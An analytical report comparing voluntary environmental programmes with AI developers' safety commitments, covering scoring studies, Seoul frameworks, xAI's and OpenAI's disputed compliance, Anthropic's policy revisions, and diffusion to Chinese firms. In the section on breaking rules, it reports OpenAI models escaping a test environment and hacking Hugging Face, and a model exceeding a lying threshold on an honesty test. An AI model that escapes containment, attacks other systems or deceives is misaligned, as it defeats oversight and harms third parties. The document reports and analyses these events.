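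Federal data for 1996 to 2005 cover 127 power stations whose owners were founding partners in the programme and 177 whose owners stayed out. After the launch, both groups reused about 6 percentage points more of their fly ash, the fine powder that filters catch in the chimney. The difference between the groups was not significant, so by the usual test the programme had failed.

By 2003–2005, power stations outside the programme were reusing about 14 percentage points more of their ash in states where many ash buyers had joined, but showed almost no increase in states where few had. This pattern would fit cement makers learning about ash through the programme and then buying it from the nearest power station, whether or not that station was a partner.

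The states with many buyers in the programme were not a random sample. Most had a university centre that worked on coal ash, and buyers may have joined where the market was already growing. Still, the pattern is the most direct evidence from any of these programmes that comparing members with outsiders can miss a real effect. It suggests that the effect spread through customers, but does not show that power stations copied one another.

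### ISO 14001 and export markets

Customers also help explain the spread of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To be certified, a factory must set up a system for managing its effect on the environment and pass an outside audit. Like Responsible Care's audits, the standard sets no limit on emissions. By the end of 2009, more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries were certified, according to *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*.

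Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, found that trade could strengthen environmental standards, although critics of globalisation often argue that it weakens them as countries compete to cut costs. In their study of 108 countries over seven years, a country's firms were more likely to adopt ISO 14001 if firms in its main export markets had already done so. Trade alone did not have this effect. A supplier might seek a certificate because a foreign buyer asks for one, or because it expects certified rivals to win the contract.

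Greater adoption among countries that export to early adopters is good evidence of diffusion, because a worldwide increase in environmental concern would not by itself produce this pattern. Some doubt remains, since trading partners may also face similar conditions.

Prakash and Potoski measured the spread of ISO 14001 certification, which is how a factory joins the programme. Their result therefore doesn't show that the programme changed factories that stayed out, or that certified factories pollute less. Other researchers have studied pollution directly, with mixed results. In a 2013 draft reviewing this work, Vidovic and colleagues consider the most systematic studies to be those by Potoski and Prakash in 2005 and Michael Toffel in 2006, which both found that certified American facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. King and others found in 2005 that certification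 was not associated with lower emissions and mainly served to show outsiders that a facility was working on its management system.

Joining ISO 14001 may also improve compliance with government regulations. Potoski and Prakash found this effect in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a study of about 3,700 American facilities. Their *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014) found that the standard's effect on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations are, so results from American facilities may not apply elsewhere.

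ISO 14001 audits are sometimes associated with lower pollution, but the very similar audits in Responsible Care were not. Part of the reason may be that well-run factories are the most willing to seek an ISO certificate. The chemical association required all its members to get certified at about the same time, including companies that would never have volunteered, so the Responsible Care study gives a better idea of how an audit affects a reluctant company.

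### Monitoring, sanctions and the order of joining

In 2008 Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined the results of nine studies of voluntary programmes. According to Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008), non-members performed 24% better than members of programmes that let companies monitor themselves. Darnall thinks the lack of outside checks allows some members to take credit without doing the work. She also blames weak goals, since a company can meet every requirement of an easy programme and still do less than a non-member that sets itself a demanding goal. The 24% gap could overstate how badly these programmes worked if non-members had learned from them.

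Outside monitoring is popular, but the evidence for it is not clear-cut. Self-monitored programmes have a poor record, but when Responsible Care added independent audits, its members' pollution did not fall any faster. The effect of audits probably depends a great deal on what the auditors measure, and the annual pollution reports show that emissions can be measured directly in the chemical industry.

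The most encouraging example of sanctions comes from nuclear power. American nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. This suggests that an association that cannot easily punish its members can still refer them to a regulator. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so one cannot attribute the whole difference in their results to sanctions.

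The difference between early and late joiners varies by programme. In Climate Challenge, early members did more than late ones. In Responsible Care, later recruits looked much like existing members, and King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies rushed to join. In the coal ash programme, the founding partners had been reusing less ash than outsiders, while the companies that joined later had been reusing the most. One plausible reason is that the programmes offered different benefits. Climate Challenge gave late joiners a share of the political credit for little effort, while the ash programme offered help finding buyers, which mattered most to companies struggling to find them.

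A sponsor can learn which pattern applies by recording when each member joined and reporting early and late members separately. The coal ash programme's website listed later partners without their joining dates, so the comparison of members with non-members could not include those partners.

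## How far AI developers have kept their safety commitments

Researchers could check what Responsible Care members did against annual pollution reports, but nobody collects comparable figures on AI developers. The companies largely decide what to publish about their testing and security, and outsiders checking whether they keep their commitments have to start from those documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and there are no standard external audits.

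### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they split the commitment to protect model weights into three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

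A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator describes. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company reported what its models can do, which helps sell the models. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

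These figures come from the results section of a version shortened for a 2025 conference. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the abstract published in the conference proceedings. The shortened version also gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The 17% average matches the company scores. Eleven companies scored zero, three earned two of the three points, and the other two must have earned one each, so the average is (3 × 66.7% + 2 × 33.3%) ÷ 16, or about 17%.

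The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suggest that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better, which would be screening. Inflection's score supports this. It signed in July but scored only 36.7%, while the other six July signatories, all members of an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74.4%. Signing early seems to have mattered less than being the kind of company the White House had in mind. Some later signatories mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights has little to do with their business.

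### What the scores cannot show

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it scores zero on weight security. Because companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, the 17% average for weight security is weak evidence that companies left their weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company publicly met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

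Other scores are too generous. The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images has the highest average, 92.2%, but half of the companies passed automatically because they made no models that produce either. Excluding those companies from that commitment lowers the overall score from 53.3% to 50%. All sixteen companies also earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything there.

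A yes-or-no indicator also doesn't distinguish good practices from poor ones. In 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid people who reported security flaws, as promised, but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment was so vague that even these programmes arguably complied.

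More importantly, the scores estimate what the signatories do with the commitments in place, but they don't show whether the commitments changed any company's conduct. Wang and colleagues did not score companies that had refused to sign, or the signatories as they were before they signed. They searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first signatures, so a company could earn points for practices it already had. They recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment.

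### Twelve of twenty Seoul signatories

The Seoul commitments set a deadline for companies to publish a frontier safety framework. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives it as 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Twenty companies had signed the commitments by then.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a running list of companies that have published such policies. In mid-March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR listed seven signatories, including Nvidia, that had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other eleven signatories included xAI. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, xAI's framework was then a draft made up largely of placeholders, and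 a fuller version followed in August 2025, six months late.

Nvidia then published a framework, bringing the total to twelve, and METR still counted twelve in December 2025. The six companies that had published nothing were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as having failed, and notes that the eight include all three Chinese signatories.

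Two of the eight, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers seven of the twenty Seoul signatories, so if the twelve earlier frameworks were still in place, between 12 and 18 signatories had one in June 2026.

Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul pledge, which also calls for risk thresholds and a promise to halt if the developer can't keep a model below them. In December 2025, METR recorded which frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, and which set conditions for halting deployment or development. Combining those lists gives lower figures than counting published frameworks.

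| What the company had published by December 2025 | Signatories (of 20) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier safety framework | 12 | 60% |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| A framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 | 30% |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The last row is stricter than the Seoul text, which doesn't require thresholds to refer to capabilities. A company that leaves the conditions for halting out of its framework has still promised at Seoul to halt, but nobody can tell from the framework when the company thinks that promise would apply.

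### Grading the frameworks

Other evaluators have graded the quality of the frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a review by the French nonprofit SaferAI that used 65 criteria, each scored from 0% (the framework didn't mention the principle) to 100% (the company had carried out the measure in an exemplary way). On a similar set of 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the twelve published frameworks scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from practices that at least one competitor already follows.

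The AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, based on 37 indicators. They graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, with an A worth 4.0.

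| Company | Seoul signatory | Published framework | Grade for framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

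Unlike the study by Wang and colleagues, the index includes two companies that never signed, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Alibaba Cloud scored almost the same as Z.ai, a signatory, and DeepSeek scored higher than Mistral, another signatory. Two non-signatories are too few to estimate the effect of signing. The comparison is also slightly biased in the signatories' favour, because companies without a framework got some credit for having signed safety commitments.

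The experts graded whether the companies' practices were adequate, not how many commitments the companies kept. A company could keep all its promises and still get a D, partly because some indicators concern things that the companies never promised, such as endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

The index has less information on whether companies apply their frameworks. It lists Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's rating rests on the company's own answer to the survey, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report. The reviewers found that, by OpenAI's own disclosure, outside experts had finished testing a model only after many OpenAI employees had been using it for some time. Testing that late can still protect the public from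 a dangerous release, but it can't prevent harm from the model's earlier use inside the company.

### Breaking a rule that is in force

A company can fall short of a commitment by breaking it, by not publishing enough for anyone to check, or by changing it before it applies. Graders often combine these failures in one score, although each takes different evidence to establish.

The clearest recent breach is probably xAI's. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that one week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it carries out tasks on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok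 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

Like the tonnage limit in the Washington Naval Treaty, a limit of 50% leaves little room for interpretation. xAI's defence works only if its framework already excluded coding models when it released this one. The company might also argue that it never bound itself, since the framework describes thresholds that it "may utilize", a phrase METR quotes in its survey. But if the threshold was optional, xAI had not really set one, and the Seoul commitments required it to.

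The case against OpenAI is more open to dispute. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for that ability, so under its interpretation the safeguards depend on a finding it can't reliably make. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

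An AI company that wants to release a model also interprets the safety framework that governs the release. The Pentagon's lawyers were in much the same position when they decided which missile defence tests the ABM Treaty allowed. The Soviet Union could at least object as the other party to the treaty, but no independent body can settle a dispute over a company's framework before the company releases its model.

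A court may soon examine some of OpenAI's other promises. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling its promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its models were escaping, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight.

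OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself had called the attack a "warning shot".

No court has ruled on these allegations. The suit relies on state law about public nuisance and unfair business practices, so a ruling would not directly decide whether OpenAI kept the Seoul or White House commitments. The suit could still help answer that question, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records that Wang and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute could not obtain.

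### Not publishing enough to check

Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether a company broke its rule. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. That looks like a material increase, but Google published no new evaluation with the update.

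When the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said that it had also run further evaluations and that these supported the launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, a document describing a model and its testing. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update. If so, people used the new model for a week while Google referred to tests of its predecessor.

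Google may have kept its promise to evaluate if it ran the additional evaluations before the launch. The public evidence does not show whether it did so, ran them afterwards, or tested very little. Wang and colleagues score missing evidence as zero, so an auditor using their method would record a failure here when the result should be recorded as "unknown".

Companies that never published a framework, such as Mistral and Z.ai, are even harder to assess. They clearly broke their promise to publish one, but nobody can check whether they kept their promise to hold risks below their thresholds, because they have not published any.

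### Changing a rule before it applies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a set of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly for later. If Anthropic couldn't provide the safeguards a model required, it was supposed to pause.

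In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed this commitment to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry.

The revision also added some obligations. Anthropic (2026) says it will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and that outside experts will review them in certain circumstances, though its models at the time didn't yet require a review. It also says it will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and grade its own progress.

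Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, it had expected its tests to show whether a model had passed a threshold, but often they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. Third, a company acting alone might not be able to provide the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

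Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, a senior colleague who helped design the original policy, said it had created great pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't believe the company gave in. His account still shows a weakness in any rule of this kind, because the company that would have to pause also decides whether its model has reached the threshold.

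Anthropic removed the pause before any model had reached the higher levels, so the removal did not break the old policy. An auditor who compares Anthropic's conduct with the policy in force at the time would find full compliance both before and after the change. The auditor would also need to record the date, because Anthropic revises the policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

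Anthropic can revise its own policy but not the Seoul commitments, in which it promised to halt with no exception for what competitors do. In the AGORA copy of the text, signatories also promise to adhere to these commitments. Version 3.0 of its policy might therefore lead Anthropic to breach the Seoul pledge if it built a model that it couldn't make safe enough. But Anthropic also sets the thresholds for halting, so it could change those too.

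The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully. In December 2025, METR credited six companies, including these three and Anthropic, with thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development. The two assessments may partly concern the same documents, since METR recorded whether a framework contains such conditions, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged how firm they are. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI did endorse the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

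A law can make a published framework harder to ignore. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says this document is much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and lists risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. If she is right, Anthropic's most detailed promises remain voluntary, and California can enforce only vague ones.

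### Keeping a commitment at a cost

Little can be learned from a company keeping a promise that was easy to keep, so the most informative cases are those in which a company gave something up. Even then, it may have done so for reasons other than the promise.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. To meet the standard in its policy, it had developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, and that it would treat them as requirements for a launch.

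Some details support this account. The safeguards matched a standard that Anthropic had described in advance, and the company says it developed the classifiers to comply. It also says it applied the safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, although a company trying to avoid its commitment could have used that uncertainty as an excuse not to.

But the same uncertainty means that the rule alone did not settle such cases. Someone at Anthropic had to decide to be cautious, and might have made the same decision without a written policy, out of concern about biological weapons or the company's reputation. OpenAI has also used classifiers against biological weapons, though Anthropic believes its own policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its policy worked. It moderately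 supports the claim that the policy influenced which safeguards Anthropic built and when, and weakly supports the claim that Anthropic would otherwise have launched its models without them.

Anthropic also says it implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs" to the company. Before reaching later safety levels, which it expected to cost much more, it removed its commitment to pause. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern, since their theory is that governments keep unenforced promises when the promises are easy to keep. One company's history can't confirm the theory, especially because Anthropic thinks it could not provide some of the later safeguards alone, and if so, no penalty could make it provide them.

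Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice in its dealings with the US military. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Seoul commitments on severe risks do not include these limits, but the refusal shows that Anthropic was willing to give up business for a restriction it had set itself, whether out of conviction, fear of losing staff and customers, or reluctance to abandon a public position.

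Restrictions on military use are also hard to verify. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He still maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

A developer may withdraw a model because a government ordered it to, rather than to keep a safety commitment. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Anthropic complied, but someone who saw only the withdrawal might credit the company's safety policy.

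## How far AI safety commitments have spread to other organisations

In September 2023 Anthropic was the only AI developer with a frontier safety framework. Eighteen months later twelve companies had published one, and California, New York and the European Union have since asked large developers for something similar. The idea has clearly spread, but it is harder to tell how much of it the later frameworks kept, why companies adopted it, and whether it has reached anyone who had not signed a pledge.

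### From one policy to twelve

METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic write its policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. METR published the general idea a few days later in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer would name the dangerous capabilities it could not yet handle safely, test its models for them, and describe the protections it would need before going further. If a model developed one of these capabilities before the protections were ready, the developer would pause. METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators would eventually borrow the tested practices and hire the people who had run them.

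| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes its proposal |
| 27 October 2023 | The UK government publishes a list of seven companies' safety policies |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
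| June and July 2024 | Naver and Magic publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft |
| March 2025 | Nvidia becomes the twelfth company with a framework |

The best evidence that the Seoul commitments changed something comes from February 2025, the month of the deadline the companies had accepted. Six companies that had gone without a framework since Anthropic published its own all produced one that month. Neither admiration for Anthropic nor general worry about AI would explain the timing. Some of these companies may have been going to write their policies anyway, but the deadline at least affected when they did so.

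The Seoul commitments can't explain the first three frameworks in the same way. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy four days before the summit. The approaching summit may still have affected the timing, since Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the policy there.

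By December 2025, METR had listed safety frameworks from twelve companies, all of which have joined the Seoul commitments. The frameworks spread only among parties to the commitments, with the partial exception of Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Magic was not among the original sixteen signatories and seems to have published its policy before it joined.

### What the later companies kept

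In the December 2025 edition of its "Common Elements" survey, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first three companies to publish one, had all nine. Six of the nine later frameworks had fewer.

| Element | All twelve companies | The nine later companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | 9 |
| Arrangements for oversight | 12 | 9 |
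| A plan for updating the framework | 12 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 6 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 4 |

Only three of the later companies (Meta, G42 and Microsoft) included every element, while Cohere included four. The elements that every company adopted are ones a software firm could offer without testing for catastrophic risks. The least common elements are expensive or could delay a product. For example, to draw out a model's full capabilities, testers may have to retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, then give it the tools a determined attacker would use.

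Even these counts are generous, because METR includes vague commitments as well as specific ones. For example, it counts both Microsoft and Nvidia as having set conditions for halting development. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, while Nvidia refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without describing what would make a pause necessary.

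The frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. Eleven of the twelve address biological or chemical weapons, while Cohere's concentrates on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Only six cover models that could automate AI research. Meta's and G42's frameworks have all nine elements but do not cover this risk, so either company could follow its framework fully and never test for that ability.

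A count of twelve published frameworks exaggerates how far METR's original idea has spread. All twelve companies adopted the name and format, but at most eight adopted the promise to stop building a model, which could burden a company the most.

### Anthropic's account of its influence

Anthropic assessed what earlier versions of its policy had achieved when it released version 3.0 in February 2026. It had hoped the policy would force it to build stronger safeguards and would start a "race to the top", in which competitors adopted similar policies and governments drew on them. Anthropic thinks both happened. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", and that the principles behind such frameworks helped inform laws in California, New York and Europe.

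Anthropic had also hoped to create more agreement about the risks of AI. If one of its models reached a dangerous threshold, it planned to show the evidence to other companies and governments and persuade them to act too. It reports that this mostly did not happen, because it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. A developer that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking its competitors to slow down. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of how much its models helped people with biological work, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

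Anthropic has an interest in this verdict because it was dropping its commitment to pause, and a record of influence made the old policy look worthwhile despite the change. A company's admission of failure is usually more believable than its claims of success, but this admission was also convenient, because Anthropic cited the ambiguity of its thresholds as a reason for the revision.

The claim about timing is partly right. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, but Google DeepMind took eight months.

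### Imitation, advisers and government requests

OpenAI certainly knew about the earlier policies. In an October 2023 update for the UK's AI summit, OpenAI (2023) reported that it was developing a "Preparedness Framework". It explained that it would not call this a Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's name for its own, because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale, for instance because of a better algorithm. In the framework, OpenAI (2023) credited other organisations with publishing such policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do the same.

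But OpenAI had a form of safety review before Anthropic had a policy. A safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft had to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability, and it had already reviewed GPT-4, released in March 2023. The board dealt only with release, while OpenAI's later framework also covered development. So OpenAI could have copied at most the extension to development and the habit of publishing thresholds in advance from Anthropic.

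The wording of the frameworks provides some direct evidence of copying, though the clearest example does not trace back to Anthropic. In 2023 OpenAI graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed itself to release only models that it graded medium or below once safeguards were in place. Microsoft's 2025 framework uses the same four grades, and Microsoft also aims to keep its models at medium after safeguards. Both companies reserve the top grade for biological or chemical risks such as helping an expert "develop a highly dangerous novel threat". The shared grades alone are weak evidence of copying, because security researchers have long used them for software flaws. The shared cut-off and phrase suggest more strongly that Microsoft borrowed from OpenAI, its closest partner, or that both companies drew on the same earlier draft.

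Other similarities are looser. Anthropic planned to retest a model after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements. Naver planned to test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Naver may have adapted Anthropic's design, but engineers who wanted to catch both sudden and gradual progress could easily have arrived at a similar one independently.

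Google DeepMind's case is more mixed. It described its first framework as following the emerging approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term. A footnote in a later version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* links to the government's paper, METR's list of frameworks, and the policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The footnote shows that the company had read its competitors' policies, but not which of the linked sources influenced it most.

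METR is an obvious common source. Besides helping Anthropic, it has advised developers on their frameworks and piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If companies receive advice from the same people, similarities between their policies are weak evidence that they imitated one another. METR may be responsible for some of the influence that Anthropic claims. But other developers could more easily have ignored a proposal that none had adopted, so Anthropic may have mattered by going first.

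The companies were also responding to governments. Before its summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One area was responsible capability scaling, meaning a plan for managing risk as models become more powerful. OpenAI responded by describing its unfinished framework. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also responded, but they did not publish a framework of the kind METR counts until February 2025. These three companies probably published because they had promised to do so by a deadline, since the request for information had not led them to.

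Public alarm could have prompted all the companies to act at once, without copying one another. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This alarm helps to explain why companies wanted to publish something about severe risks, but not why so many of them chose the same design, in which a test result triggers a prepared set of safeguards.

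The evidence supports a modest version of Anthropic's claim. Its policy and METR's proposal probably influenced the form of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, but government requests and public alarm might have led both companies to write some policy without Anthropic's example. The Seoul deadline better explains why most of the later companies wrote theirs. Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly, because negotiators at Seoul already had its policy and two others to consult when they asked every company for thresholds and conditions for halting.

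Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging competitors to use classifiers that block help with biological weapons. That would be more impressive than the spread of a document, because it would affect what models do for their users. But OpenAI described a monitor of this kind in April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated its own stronger safeguards. OpenAI might have learned from research on the technique that Anthropic had published a few months earlier, but it could not have been copying the launch.

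### DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies

China is the best place to look for diffusion beyond the Seoul signatories. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at the summit, but in December 2024 seventeen, including DeepSeek, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds that their promises about red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation are similar to those in the Seoul text, and sometimes identically worded. He concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones directly. The Seoul organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so at least some of those companies knew what their foreign competitors were being asked to sign.

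Much of the shared content predates Seoul, because the Seoul text repeats the White House commitments of July 2023. Identical language in the Chinese commitments could therefore have come from either document. The most distinctive part of the Seoul pledge is its requirement to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and Singer finds that the Chinese commitments lack this focus. He suggests that the Chinese government may have seen such red lines as too restrictive when it wanted AI to strengthen the economy.

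The Chinese text also goes beyond the Seoul commitments in some respects. It sets more detailed requirements for securing data and critical infrastructure, and it calls for safety measures in open-source projects, where Chinese companies are especially strong. The drafters seem to have adapted a foreign model to local priorities.

Besides any influence from companies outside China, the Chinese commitments had official backing. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and an industry alliance that the ministry guides led the work. A Chinese company therefore had good reason to sign, whatever it thought of OpenAI or Anthropic. This backing could also make the commitments matter more than an ordinary pledge. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation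 algorithms and deepfakes.

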